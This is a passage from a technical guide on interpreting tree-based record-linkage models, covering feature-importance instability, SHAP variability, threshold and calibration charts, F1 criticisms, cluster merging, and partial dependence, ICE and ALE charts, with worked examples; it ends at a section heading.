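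The result depends mostly on the assumption, which Caraker and colleagues justify by symmetry. If swapping A and B would leave the distribution of the data unchanged, then swapping them inside a model that favours A gives an equally accurate model that favours B. Training can reach both models only if there is some source of variation. When XGBoost used every row and every feature for each tree, 50 different seeds produced 50 identical rankings. When each model trained on a different 80 percent of the rows, 45 pairs of features became unstable. A matching team with a fixed program and fixed training data may therefore see a stable chart until someone adds new labelled pairs.

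Correlated features make a ranking unstable only if they also have similar importance. In the breast cancer data, a measurement of perimeter and one of area have a correlation of 0.98 and swap places in 48 percent of comparisons between models. Another pair has a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, and swaps in only 2 percent. Among MAMBA's comparators, Jaro and Jaro-Winkler similarity are likely to swap places because one is a small modification of the other. The positional q-gram measure probably stays ranked above the cosine measure because it separates matches from non-matches much better.

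The theorem comes with several other claims that have weaker support:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| No ranking is faithful, stable and complete under the Rashomon property | Proved, and checked by computer in the proof language Lean |
| In boosting, the first-chosen feature gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the importance of a feature with which it has correlation ρ | Derived from assumed formulas for how often each feature is used |
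| In a random forest, this ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows | Informal argument |
| Rankings are unstable in 68 percent of public datasets | Survey |

The formula for boosting gives a split-count ratio of 5.3 at a correlation of 0.9, but the ratio measured in XGBoost models was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth, so the formula is at best a rough guide. The contrast with forests is plausible because independent trees should use equivalent features about equally often. But the theorem covers forests too, so two bars in a forest's importance chart that differ by 1 percent can still swap places when the model is retrained. An operator who looks at the lengths of the bars has less reason to care about that swap.

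Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds on each of 77 datasets. A dataset counted as unstable if, for at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, more than 10 percent of the models disagreed with the majority about which of the two was more important. Fifty-two datasets were unstable, including 40 of the 43 with at least 20 features.

One pair anywhere in the ranking is enough to meet this definition, so the survey doesn't show that 68 percent of charts have an unreliable top feature. Caraker and colleagues consider 68 percent a lower bound, because a sample of 20 models can miss an unstable pair. But a pair can also cross the threshold by chance when its reversal rate across all possible models is below it. If 5 percent of all possible models would reverse a pair, the pair has a 7.5 percent chance of crossing the threshold with 20 models, and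 a dataset with dozens of correlated pairs has many opportunities for this to happen.

### When the explanation changes but the model doesn't

Some SHAP charts change even without retraining. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) use the term explanation multiplicity for cases where repeated runs of one method give substantially different explanations of the same case. To compare the sources of variation, they first varied the random training seed while keeping the explainer's settings fixed, then kept the model fixed and varied the explainer's background rows.

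In one example, a neural network gave a loan applicant a 94 percent probability of being a bad credit risk. One run of the explainer listed the credit amount, existing credits and loan duration as the three most important features. Another run, with the same model and applicant, listed savings, the checking account and credit history.

On a larger credit dataset, the top three features for a neural network differed in 49 percent of comparisons between runs that used 100 background rows, and in 19 percent between runs that used 1,600. The numerical differences between the explanations were small by the researchers' standard, but small changes can reorder features with similar SHAP values.

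These figures probably overstate the problem for matching models. Hwang and colleagues used Kernel SHAP and Permutation SHAP, which estimate SHAP values by sampling. TreeSHAP calculates them directly, so a repeated run gives different values only if the developer uses the interventional version and draws new background rows. For a tree ensemble, most of the variation should therefore come from retraining. Retraining was also generally the larger source of variation in Hwang and colleagues' two smallest datasets, which had 392 and 988 rows. MAMBA's 1,900 training pairs are closer in size to those than to the 45,000 rows of the larger datasets.

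They also found that stable explanations can still be inaccurate. Replacing randomly chosen background rows with 100 cluster centres made the results much more consistent. But for a decision tree on the larger credit dataset, the top three features then differed from those based on the full training data in 89 percent of cases, compared with 6 percent for the random rows.

### Averages, ties and totals by field

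Suppose an organisation uses a model identical to the example tree, and its name similarity comes from comparator A. A retrained model might use comparator B instead. Their impurity importances would be:

| Model | A | B | Names in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model in use | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Retrained model | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Average over many models | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.21 |

Averaging gives a stable ranking of the features that models trained on these data tend to use, but it describes the model in use less accurately. If the code that computes A failed, that model would lose all its information about names, although someone reading the averaged chart would think it also relies on B. Caraker and colleagues therefore treat DASH as an audit of the working model and advise organisations to record both rankings.

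Averaging can also require many models. Their formula requires 2.71 × (σ/Δ)² models to limit swaps to 5 percent, where Δ is the average difference between two features' importances and σ is how much that difference varies between models. For the perimeter and area measurements, Δ/σ is about 0.15, so the formula gives 120 models. In their test, the pair swapped places in 45 percent of comparisons between single models, 30 percent between averages of 25 models, and none between averages of 50. The zero is probably an artefact, because 50 models were all they had, enough for only one such average. The reasoning behind the formula implies about 14 percent.

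Averaging also does not protect against a change in the training data. In an experiment that varied the data and the training seeds separately, the choice of data accounted for 74 percent of the remaining variance in DASH's importance scores.

The developer could also show A and B as tied. Caraker and colleagues suggest training five models and dividing the average difference in importance between two features by its standard error. If the result is below 1.96, the developer treats the order as unsettled and trains more models or reports a tie. A tie reflects what retraining could change, but it can hide that the model in use relies on A alone. It means only that five models were too few to separate the features, not that they are equally useful. With 26 overlapping comparators, much of the chart could end up tied.

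Adding up importance by field avoids most of these problems. The total for names is 0.21 in every row of the table, and it describes the model in use. The total doesn't show how the comparators within a field rank, but an operator checking a link compares names and addresses, not q-grams. Caraker and colleagues also recommend reporting a total for each correlated group and warning that the order within the group is unstable.

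How to calculate the total depends on the importance measure. Impurity importances can be added. For SHAP, the developer should add the signed values for each pair of records before taking absolute values. If two name comparators contribute +0.10 and −0.04, names moved the match score by 0.06, not 0.14. Permutation losses don't add up in this way, so the developer needs to shuffle the whole field at once.

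Totals by field have two weaknesses. Impurity scores favour continuous features, which can inflate the total for names. Fields can also overlap, as town and postcode do, and then their totals may swap places for the same reason A and B did. A developer can check for this by retraining the model several times and comparing the order of the fields. In one simulation with a correlation of 0.9 within groups, features from the same group swapped places in 48 percent of comparisons, but features from different groups did so in fewer than 2 percent. If two fields swap, the chart can show them as tied.

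## What does a threshold chart show?

A threshold chart shows how a model's links change as someone moves the cut-off. A developer can draw one for any kind of model, using only a score and a label for each pair and not the features.

A program draws the chart by scoring a set of labelled pairs and sorting them by score. It then lowers the match threshold from the highest score to the lowest, counting the links and the correct links at each step. The chart usually plots precision, recall and F1 as curves against the threshold. Some charts also show the number of links, or the number of pairs that would go to clerical review.

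### Plateaus and jumps

The example tree gives only three different scores, so the whole sweep fits in a small table:

| Match threshold | Links | Correct links | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.956 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Above 0.133, up to 0.956 | 90 | 86 | 0.956 | 0.86 | 0.905 |
| Above 0.011, up to 0.133 | 120 | 90 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.818 |
| 0.011 or lower | 1,000 | 100 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.182 |

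Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.9 doesn't change which pairs are linked, because no pair scores in between. Lowering it from 0.14 to 0.13 adds 30 links, 26 of them false. If a program reports 0.5 as the best threshold for this tree, it has picked one value from a wide range of equally good ones.

A large ensemble produces many more distinct scores, so its steps are smaller and the curves look smooth. Some large steps can remain because pairs with identical comparison features always get identical scores. For instance, all pairs that agree exactly on every field may cross the threshold together.

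Recall cannot rise as the threshold rises, because a stricter threshold adds no links. Precision usually rises but can fall. If the ten highest-scoring pairs included two pairs of twins with similar names, precision would be 0.80 at a threshold that accepted only those ten.

### Why training pairs flatter the curve

Gross and Mueller-Smith chose a threshold of 0.42 for their criminal justice forest because F1 peaked there on the million training pairs. The counts in Gross and Mueller-Smith's December 2020 draft imply a precision of 0.965 and a recall of 0.977 on those pairs. On the 16.6 million candidate pairs they had held out, precision was 0.931 and recall 0.950. (The recall of 0.89 they report overall also counts the matches that blocking had removed.)

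Performance drops on new pairs because a forest partly memorises its labels. Suppose the trees in a forest keep splitting on the random number R from an earlier section until every leaf is pure. Each tree trains on a random draw that includes about 63 percent of the pairs, so about 63 percent of the trees return a training pair's own label. The 4 false pairs in the example's top leaf would score about 0.35, and all 100 true matches would score at least 0.63. Any threshold between those values would give perfect precision and recall on the training pairs, but the forest would do no better than the original tree on new pairs.

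A developer can avoid this by drawing the chart from held-out pairs, or by scoring each pair only with the trees that did not train on it. Gross and Mueller-Smith lost only about three points of F1, probably because their training set was so large. They also trained 100 forests at each of several smaller training-set sizes, and precision was especially erratic with 50,000 pairs or fewer. They suggest this is partly because small samples contain too few borderline pairs to locate the best threshold.

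### Why MAMBA's precision fell to 80 percent

The precision of MAMBA, the Census Bureau's business matcher, fell from over 95 percent in cross-validation to about 80 percent on 700 hand-coded pairs. At the default threshold of 0.5, 50.36 percent of the 700 pairs were correct links and 12.51 percent were false links. Memorisation can't explain the drop, because cross-validation never tests a forest on its own training pairs.

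MAMBA declared about 440 matches among the 700 pairs, which gives a margin of error of about 4 points, so chance can't explain a gap of 15 points.

A lower share of true matches would reduce precision, but it probably can't explain the whole gap either. MAMBA linked 26 percent of the non-matches among the 700 pairs. If it had linked non-matches at that rate in cross-validation, it could have reached 95 percent precision and recall only if about 84 percent of the training pairs were true matches. That seems unlikely, because a third of the training pairs came from the lowest band of similarity. The non-matches in the second test were probably harder to classify.

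This may be because of how Cuffe and Goldschlag chose the training pairs. They drew equal numbers of pairs with average similarities of 0.5 to 0.7, 0.7 to 0.9, and 0.9 to 1. They left out perfect matches and any pair with a similarity below 0.5 on either the name or the address. In use, MAMBA scores pairs whose average similarity is above 0.5. It could therefore score two branches of a chain with identical names and very different addresses, although the training data contained no such pair.

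Tuning may have added a little to the gap. MAMBA tests many combinations of forest settings and keeps the one with the highest cross-validated precision, and the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be above the true value.

Cuffe and Goldschlag suggest raising the threshold to 0.6, which they expect to remove many false links and only a few correct ones. They base this on a plot of the same 700 pairs and give no numbers. To bring precision back to 95 percent, the change would have to remove about 69 of the 88 false links without removing any correct ones. The new threshold would also need to be tested on other pairs, because they chose it after seeing these pairs.

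### What the labelled pairs represent

The effect of the share of true matches is easy to calculate for the example tree. At a threshold of 0.5, the tree links 86 percent of true matches and 0.44 percent of non-matches. If those two rates stayed the same in other files, recall would also stay the same, but precision would not:

| True matches among candidate pairs | Precision at 0.5 | Precision at 0.1 |
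|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.995 | 0.964 |
| 10% | 0.956 | 0.750 |
| 1% | 0.662 | 0.214 |

Labelled samples often contain a much larger share of true matches than the files the model is used on. A threshold chart based on such a sample will overstate precision unless it is adjusted for the difference.

If the developer knows how the sample was selected, weights can correct the curve. Suppose reviewers label all 120 pairs with the same date of birth, but only 88 of the 880 others. Each of those 88 must then count ten times. The sample would contain on average only one of the ten true matches with differing dates, so without weights, recall at a threshold of 0.5 would appear to be 86/91 = 0.945 instead of 0.86.

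The weights also magnify the effect of chance on the recall estimate. The 88 pairs have a 35 percent chance of containing none of those ten matches, which would give an estimate of 0.96, and a 19 percent chance of containing two, which would give 0.78. Recall is generally hard to measure because the missed matches are scattered among a huge number of low-scoring pairs.

Precision is easier to estimate, because reviewers need to check only the links. But 86 correct links out of 90 still give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.89 to 0.98, so a difference of one or two percentage points between thresholds is weak evidence in a sample of this size. None of these corrections deals with wrong labels or with matches lost to blocking, which a later section covers.

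### When a score works as a probability

A model is calibrated if, among the pairs with a given score, the share of true matches equals that score. The example tree is calibrated on its own training pairs by construction. In a file where 1 percent of candidate pairs match, it would still give its top group a score of 0.956, but only 66 percent of that group would be true matches.

If only the share of matches has changed, the developer can correct the scores directly. The odds of a match before any comparison were 1 to 9 in training and are 1 to 99 in the new file, 11 times lower. Dividing the top group's odds of 21.5 to 1 by 11 gives 1.95 to 1, or a probability of 0.66.

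Forests and boosted models also tend to be miscalibrated in different ways. A forest's score can be close to 1 only if nearly all its trees agree. Random differences between trees therefore pull scores away from 0 and 1, and almost all pairs with scores around 0.9 may be matches. Boosting sums corrections in log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit, so too many rounds can push scores too close to 0 or 1. The size and even the direction of the error depend on the settings, so a developer has to check each model's calibration.

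The relationship between precision and recall depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring every score would shift both curves along the threshold axis, but the precision at each level of recall would stay the same. Miscalibration therefore doesn't mislead someone who chooses a threshold from a chart of representative pairs, but it does mislead someone who treats a score of 0.9 as a 90 percent chance of a match.

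It also matters when an organisation sets its threshold from costs. If a false link costs c times as much as a missed match, the threshold with the lowest expected cost for calibrated scores is c/(1 + c), which is 0.9 when c = 9. Linking the 30 pairs with a score of 0.133 adds 4 correct links and 26 false ones, so it is worthwhile only if a missed match costs at least 6.5 times as much as a false link.

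A calibration chart groups held-out pairs by score and plots the share of true matches in each group. In a similar chart that Gross and Mueller-Smith drew for their training pairs, the share of true matches rose with the score throughout, and quite sharply from about 0.4. This suggests the forest ranks pairs well, but we can't tell from training pairs whether its scores are calibrated for new ones. If the scores are not calibrated, the developer can use labelled pairs the forest has not seen to fit a curve that converts scores to match rates.

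### One threshold for different groups

An overall curve can hide large differences between groups of people. Gross and Mueller-Smith report these results for their forest, with the same threshold for everyone:

| Group | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Women | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Born in the 1960s | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Born in the 1990s | 0.96 | 0.98 |

About 10% of links between women's records were false, compared with about 6% for men. The gap was much larger in a forest trained on only 5,000 fingerprint-labelled pairs, where 17% of links were false for women (a precision of 0.83) and 5% for men (0.95).

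Changing the threshold can also affect groups unequally. Suppose 20 of the 100 true matches in the example are women. They include all 4 matches with the same date of birth and dissimilar names, who are women who changed their surnames, and 2 of the 10 with differing dates. At a threshold of 0.5, recall is 0.90 for men and 0.70 for women. At 0.1, it is 0.90 for both. Overall recall rises only from 0.86 to 0.90, so a manager looking at the overall curve might reject the lower threshold without knowing that the whole gain goes to women. A separate curve for each group would show this, although small groups need more labels for a reliable curve.

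### The dispute over F1

Many developers choose the threshold with the highest F1, as Gross and Mueller-Smith did. Hand and Christen criticise this measure in *A note on using the F-measure for evaluating record linkage algorithms*. Ilangovan (2019) summarises their criticism in *Benchmarking the Effectiveness and Efficiency of Machine Learning Algorithms for Record Linkage*. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, but it is also a weighted sum of the two, and the weights depend on the linkage algorithm, so precision and recall don't always count equally.

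The weights follow from the definition. If the model declares L links and there are M true matches, then

F1 = [L/(L + M)] × precision + [M/(L + M)] × recall

At a threshold of 0.5, the example tree declares 90 links, so precision has a weight of 90/190, or 47 percent. At 0.1, it declares 120 links, and the weight of precision rises to 55 percent. The relative importance of false links and missed matches should depend on what an organisation does with the links rather than on how many the threshold produces.

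Different outcomes can also have the same F1. At a threshold of 0.1, the tree makes 30 false links, misses 10 matches and has an F1 of 0.818. A stricter model with 72 correct links, 4 false links and 28 missed matches would have the same F1. Christen, Ziyad and Nanayakkara (2025), in *Consistently evaluating data linkage classification results*, warn that such ties, which also occur with other measures, can lead people to select a worse classifier.

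The main follow-up, by the critics themselves, is Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2021), which proposes a transformation of F1 called F-star. F-star is F1/(2 − F1), which equals the number of correct links divided by the number of pairs that are links, true matches or both. In the example, at a threshold of 0.5, it is 86/104 = 0.83. F-star is easier to interpret than F1, but the two always rise and fall together, so maximizing either gives the same threshold and the problem of the weights remains. *A Review of the F-Measure* (2023), by the same three researchers, discusses alternatives and gives advice on using F1 effectively.

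Ilangovan accepts the criticism but still reports F1 because most record linkage papers use it. This is a reasonable argument for using F1 to compare studies, but a weak one for using it to set a threshold.

Gross and Mueller-Smith's simulations show why the purpose matters. In one set, the link is the outcome, as when a researcher uses a match to a court record as a sign of reoffending. False links and missed matches both make the estimated effect of a programme too small. In the other set, the researcher can study only people with a link, and those who benefit least are the hardest to match. False links still reduce the estimate, but missed matches make it too large. The researcher then has a reason to value recall, and F1 doesn't reflect it.

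### How one link can merge two clusters

Threshold charts usually count pairs, but many systems then combine pairs into clusters, each meant to represent one person. The simplest method, which Gross and Mueller-Smith use, joins all records connected by a chain of links, so one false link can create many more false pairs than the chart shows. Suppose two people each have five records, all correctly linked. Each cluster contains 10 pairs, so there are 20 correct links. If lowering the threshold adds one false link between the clusters, all ten records become one person. This creates 25 false pairs, and precision falls from 1 to 20/45, or about 0.44.

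Messier, Elliott and Seitz (2025), in *Understanding Housing and Homelessness System Access by Linking Administrative Data*, observed this effect in 235,230 profiles of people who used shelters and housing programmes in Calgary. Their best matcher was simpler than a tree ensemble. It computed one similarity score from scrambled names and birth dates and compared it with a threshold. They tested the pairwise links on 1,101 profiles that staff had linked by hand. The table shows the results for two thresholds, with a clustering method that merges clusters when they share a profile:

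| Measure | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for pairs | 0.944 | 0.974 |
| Cluster precision | 0.924 | 0.686 |
| Cluster recall | 0.953 | 0.970 |
| Mean shelter stays, top 5% of users | 1,147 | 1,923 |
| Median shelter stays, top 5% of users | 1,016 | 1,042 |

A threshold of 0.70 would look best on a conventional threshold chart, but it made the clusters much worse. The mean number of stays rose by two-thirds while the median hardly changed, which suggests that a few huge clusters had combined many people. With a method that doesn't merge clusters in this way, cluster precision fell less, from 0.948 to 0.864.

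The pairwise test missed the problem because it was too small. At a threshold of 0.70, its results imply about three false links among some 603,000 non-matching pairs. The full linkage compared 27.7 billion pairs, so the same error rate would produce roughly 138,000 false links. At 0.75, the test found no false links. But even if the error rate were the same as at 0.70, the test would find none about 5 percent of the time, so it could hardly distinguish the two thresholds.

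Calibration may also matter. A neural network had a pairwise F1 of 0.962, higher than that of the 0.75 threshold. But its clusters from the non-merging method had an F1 of 0.910, compared with 0.942 for the threshold. The clustering method uses the scores as measures of confidence, and Messier and colleagues suspect that the network was too confident about some links.

Nanayakkara, Christen and colleagues argue in *Evaluation measure for group-based record linkage* that precision and recall are unsuitable for evaluating clusters because they assess individual pairs. A developer can at least repeat the clustering at each threshold and plot the size of the largest cluster. This needs no labels, and a sudden jump in size is a good reason to inspect the links that caused it.

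### Charts of review workload

When a system has two thresholds, the chart can show how many pairs fall between them and go to clerical review. One way to draw it is to fix the accuracy that automatic decisions must reach, then find the thresholds that leave the fewest pairs for reviewers. The example tree gives these results if the same requirement applies to links and rejections:

| Required accuracy | Automatic links | Automatic rejections | Pairs to review |
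|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90 | 910 | 0 |
| 98% | 0 | 910 | 90 |
| 99% | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

The workload goes from none of the pairs to all of them within four percentage points. The first row also shows a weakness of the method, since the system misses 14 of the 100 true matches even though 98.5 percent of its rejections are correct. Rejections look accurate when matches are rare, and rejecting all 1,000 pairs would be correct for 90 percent of them. Fellegi and Sunter's rule avoids this by limiting the share of true matches that are missed.

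Ilangovan used this kind of chart to compare a random forest, a neural network and a support vector machine, another common type of classifier. The data were North Carolina voter records from 2014 and 2017, with artificial errors in up to 60 percent of the records in one file. These are the average shares of pairs that needed review:

| Required accuracy | Random forest | Neural network | Support vector machine |
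|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20.3% | 40.8% | 40.8% |
| 99% | 14.3% | 19.9% | 20.0% |

The three models had similar F1 scores, so the forest's practical advantage showed up in the workload chart but not in F1. Lowering the requirement further, to 95 or 90 percent, saved almost no additional work.

A requirement of 100 percent makes the workload unstable, because a single false match with a high score can move the upper threshold above most of the correct links. The forest's workload at that level ranged from 7.9 to 47.1 percent. These percentages also may not predict the workload on other files well, because each test set contained 1,700 selected pairs rather than every pair that passed blocking. Ilangovan apparently also used the test labels to set the thresholds, and an organisation would not have such labels for its live data.

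### Thresholds with few or no labels

Some recent methods try to set thresholds without a large labelled sample. The simplest is to use a fixed value. Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, tested this for a system that links records with language models instead of trees. Averaged over 13 benchmarks, a fixed threshold of 0.5 had an F1 only 1.5 points lower than thresholds chosen with labelled data.

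The fixed cut-off had one important failure that the average does not show. When every voter in a North Carolina benchmark had a match in the other file, it did slightly better than the tuned cut-off. When one in five had no match, it lost 6.9 points because it linked too many of them to someone else. A cut-off borrowed from the other benchmarks had the opposite problem, losing only 0.5 points when some voters had no match but 5.2 points when every voter had one. The best choice therefore depended on how many people appeared in both files, which an organisation may not know before linking the files.

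Omar, Zamzuri and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Record Linkage for Structured Datasets Using Unsupervised Random Forests Model*, look for gaps in the scores instead. They use a random forest that learns without match labels and scores two records by how often they land in the same leaf. An algorithm then divides the scores into groups and sets an upper and a lower threshold at the boundaries. A second model is trained on the pairs above the upper threshold as matches and the pairs below the lower one as non-matches, and it then classifies the pairs in between.

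The location of a gap depends heavily on the algorithm. For one dataset of 500 records, one algorithm had an upper threshold of 0.67, which gave 40 examples of matches, and another had an upper threshold of 0.99, which gave 6. All of these examples were correct, and the best final models had an F1 of 0.99. On several datasets with more errors, one of the four algorithms found too few matches, so Omar and colleagues manually lowered its threshold by 0.1.

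The method can also fail without any sign in the scores. In one synthetic dataset, Omar and colleagues replaced missing values with zeros, and every pair the method then labelled as a match was wrong. The best final model had an F1 of 0.14. When they filled the same gaps with each field's most common value, F1 was 1.0. Checking even a few of the supposed matches by hand would have exposed the failure.

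## Where does the decision flip, and what do boundary charts show of it?

A boundary chart plots the match score against a feature's value, so a reader can see where the score crosses a fixed match threshold. This differs from a threshold chart, which shows the effect of moving the threshold while the scores stay the same. Related methods don't use a chart but search for the smallest change that would reverse the decision on one pair.

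### Why the curves have steps

A tree only checks which side of a split point a value falls on, so its score changes in steps. In the example tree, when a pair has the same date of birth, the plot of score against name similarity is flat at 0.133, jumps to 0.956 at a similarity of 0.85, and then stays flat.

With two features, the steps become rectangles, because every split draws a line parallel to one of the axes and every leaf covers the area between such lines. With more features, each leaf is a box. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) describes the output of an ensemble as a set of overlapping boxes, one from each tree. Combining trees therefore cuts the surface into smaller boxes rather than smoothing it. A forest with 100 split points on name similarity and 100 on address similarity can divide the square they form into 101 × 101 = 10,201 cells, each with a constant score.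 The region where the model predicts a match consists of whole cells, so its edge runs only horizontally and vertically.

Plotting programs often hide the steps because they compute the score at a few evenly spaced values and join the points. With five values from 0 to 1, a chart of the example tree shows a sloping line between the points at 0.75 and 1. This suggests that every small increase in name similarity raises the score, although the score rises only when similarity crosses 0.85.

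*WOODELF++* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) proposes plotting the score at the split points instead, since it can't change anywhere else. For the transaction amount in a fraud-detection model, 66 split points reproduced the curve exactly, while 100 evenly spaced values missed some of the jumps. Effects at a single value are especially easy to miss. The paper's example is a model that rates users as more suspicious if they leave their salary at the default of 60,000. In record matching, a similarity of exactly 1 can be such a value, because a forest may score identical names quite differently from nearly identical ones.

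### What each chart averages away

Four kinds of chart plot the score against feature values. They differ in how they treat the features that are not on the axis:

| Chart | Treatment of the other features | Result for name similarity (N) in the example tree |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | Each pair keeps its own values, and the chart averages over all pairs | One curve, rising from 0.026 to 0.125 |
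| Individual conditional expectation (ICE) | Each pair keeps its own values and has its own curve | 120 curves rising from 0.133 to 0.956, and 880 flat ones at 0.011 |
| Accumulated local effects (ALE) | Each pair keeps its own values, and each step averages only over pairs near that value | One curve, rising from −0.058 to 0.040 |
| Two-feature map | The chart averages over the remaining features or fixes them at one pair's values | A grid of cells, one for each combination of N and date of birth (D) |

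Partial dependence is the most common of the four. The program sets the feature to the same value v for every pair, leaves the other features alone, scores all n pairs and averages:

PD(v) = (1/n) × Σ M(v, other features of pair i)

where M is the model's score. If all 1,000 pairs in the example have dissimilar names, the 120 with the same date of birth score 0.133 and the other 880 score 0.011, which averages 0.026. If all have similar names, the average is 0.12 × 0.956 + 0.88 × 0.011 = 0.125.

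For the 120 pairs with the same date of birth, the same change in names moves the score from 0.133 to 0.956, which crosses the match threshold of 0.5 and creates the link. The curve for names is far below the threshold along its whole length, which wrongly suggests that names never decide a match. The curve for date of birth rises from 0.011 to 0.618, so a manager who drew the threshold across the chart would conclude that a matching date is enough for a link, although 30 of the 120 pairs with matching dates score only 0.133, too low for a link.

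The ICE chart avoids both mistakes by drawing a separate curve for each pair. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) introduced it in *Peeking Inside the Black Box* because an average curve can hide large differences between cases when features interact. *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (2021) notes that the partial dependence curve is the average of the ICE curves. In the example, none of the 1,000 curves looks like that average. If names and dates contributed independently to the score, all the curves would be parallel. Colouring them by date of birth shows which feature makes them differ.

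ICE charts become unreadable with many cases, as *VINE* (2019) points out, so developers usually plot a sample. A random sample of 20 pairs from the example has an 8 percent chance of including none with the same date of birth, which would make every curve flat. The risk is larger in real files. Only 3.6 percent of Gross and Mueller-Smith's candidate pairs are true matches, so 20 random pairs would include no true match about half the time. Sampling matches and non-matches separately avoids this. The curves can also differ for uninteresting reasons, including noise, overfitting and data limitations (*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, 2026).

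### Exact and approximate curves

The values 0.125 and 0.618 also appeared among the interventional predictions for the Anas with only one feature known, because both come from fixing one feature and averaging over the others. Wettenstein and colleagues use this equivalence to compute partial dependence with an algorithm they designed for SHAP.

The path-dependent version of TreeSHAP likewise corresponds to an older shortcut for partial dependence, and scikit-learn offers both the shortcut and the exact method. For a matching date of birth, the shortcut gives 0.750, while the exact method gives 0.618. The shortcut's results also depend on the order of the splits. If the tree split on names first but still gave each pair the same score as before, the shortcut's curve for names would run from 0.020 to 0.155 instead of from 0.026 to 0.125.

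Speed used to be a good reason to accept the approximation. Wettenstein and colleagues computed partial dependence for a 100-tree model on 472,432 transactions with 397 features. With five values per feature, scikit-learn took 58.5 minutes to compute the exact curves and 3.3 seconds to compute the approximate ones. Their own program took 14.5 seconds for the exact curves and 11.8 seconds to plot every split point of every feature.

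### Dates and names in the criminal justice forest

A chart of one feature is less useful when a model has 46 comparison features for a few fields. Gross and Mueller-Smith therefore drew one curve per field, using the scores of real pairs without altering any feature. For each field, they removed the part of the match score that the other fields' edit distances could predict, then plotted the remainder against the number of edits needed to make the field agree.

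Date of birth affected the score most, but only when the two dates were identical or one edit apart. A date with two wrong digits added no more to the score than a completely different one. Last names had the next largest effect, followed by first names and then middle names. Each further edit to a first or last name lowered the score by a roughly similar amount, while middle names contributed little or nothing after three edits.

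Gross and Mueller-Smith's explanation is that few people share an exact date of birth, and that a birth date doesn't change over a lifetime as a surname can. They also speculate that clerks may make fewer errors with numbers. They note that last names are more distinctive than first names, and that agencies record middle names irregularly.

The vertical axes of these charts cover small ranges, from −0.05 to 0.15 for date of birth and only −0.01 to 0.03 for middle names. Fields with such small values may still often decide a match. In the example tree, the same calculation for name similarity gives a curve from −0.045 to 0.031, because the many pairs with different dates again dilute the effect. The chart's caption wrongly describes a value of 0.03 to 0.04 for identical first names as the share of such pairs that the forest links. The value is the amount by which their score exceeds what the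 other fields predict.

Blocking also limits the comparison. In this system, two records with different dates of birth become a candidate pair only if both their first and last names sound alike. The curve for dates therefore mostly compares pairs with matching dates to pairs whose first and last names both sound alike. It can't show how much a date matters when the names are completely different, because blocking excludes pairs that differ on both the date and the names.

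The method has the advantage of using only pairs that exist, but it shows how scores and edits are associated, not how the forest's output would change if someone corrected a date.

### Values that no pair could have

Partial dependence and ICE charts assign every value on the axis to every pair, so they can create the same impossible pairs as shuffling. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) proposed accumulated local effects to avoid this extrapolation.

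*BRP-GABLE* (2026) describes the calculation, which has four steps:

1. Divide the feature's range into intervals, for instance 20 with equal numbers of cases.
2. For the cases in each interval, compute the output at its upper and lower ends, leaving the other features alone, and average the differences.
3. Add up these average differences from the lowest interval to the highest.
4. Shift the curve so that its average is zero.

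In the example tree, only the interval that contains 0.85 affects the curve. Suppose it runs from 0.80 to 0.90. Across this interval, the score rises by 0.822 for pairs with the same date of birth and doesn't change for the others. If 12 percent of the pairs in the interval share a date of birth, the average rise is 0.099, and the centred curve runs from −0.058 to 0.040.

A pair's name similarity moves by at most 0.10 in this interval, so it stays roughly consistent with the pair's edit distance. But the method still averages. The rise of 0.099 is the same as in the partial dependence chart, and it would be zero if no pair in the interval shared a date of birth. Centring also removes the level of the score, so an operator can't draw the match threshold on the chart.

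Extrapolation may distort these charts less for trees than for other models. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) tested how well a simple predictor built from a model's explanation could reproduce the model. In simulations with a correlation of 0.85 between features, these predictors achieved an R² of 0.885 and 0.905 for two tree ensembles, but only 0.541 and 0.623 for two smooth models. The proposed reason, as with shuffling, is that a tree's predictions stay within the range of its leaf scores. The study didn't test this directly, and that limit is only slightly reassuring for a matching model, whose leaf scores may range from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

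Near-duplicate features can hide an effect in these charts, as they do under shuffling, and ALE doesn't solve this. In the forest with 13 interchangeable name comparators, the partial dependence of any one comparator rises by less than 0.01, so an operator could look through all 13 charts without learning that a poor name match breaks links.

### Maps of two features

A two-feature map colours each cell by its score and shows the match threshold as a line between cells. A map of D and N describes the example tree completely, because the tree uses no other features. At a threshold of 0.5, only the cell for the same date of birth and similar names falls on the match side of the line.

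The map can also separate the joint effect of two features from their individual effects. Wettenstein and colleagues define the interaction as the joint partial dependence, minus each feature's own partial dependence, plus the average score. For the Anas, this is 0.956 − 0.618 − 0.125 + 0.100, or 0.312 using unrounded values. The effect of similar names on their own is only 0.025.

A real model has more than two features, so the map must either average over the others or fix them at the values of one pair. Averaging can mislead, just as it did in the curve for date of birth, and the resulting boundary may not apply to any actual pair. Fixing the values gives a boundary that is exact for that pair but may be wrong for the next. In both cases, it helps to plot real candidate pairs on the map, because this shows which cells are empty.

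Until recently, computing averaged maps for many features was slow. Wettenstein and colleagues estimate that scikit-learn would need 35 days to compute them for all pairs of features in the fraud data, with five values per feature, while their own program took 19 seconds.

### The nearest flip for one pair

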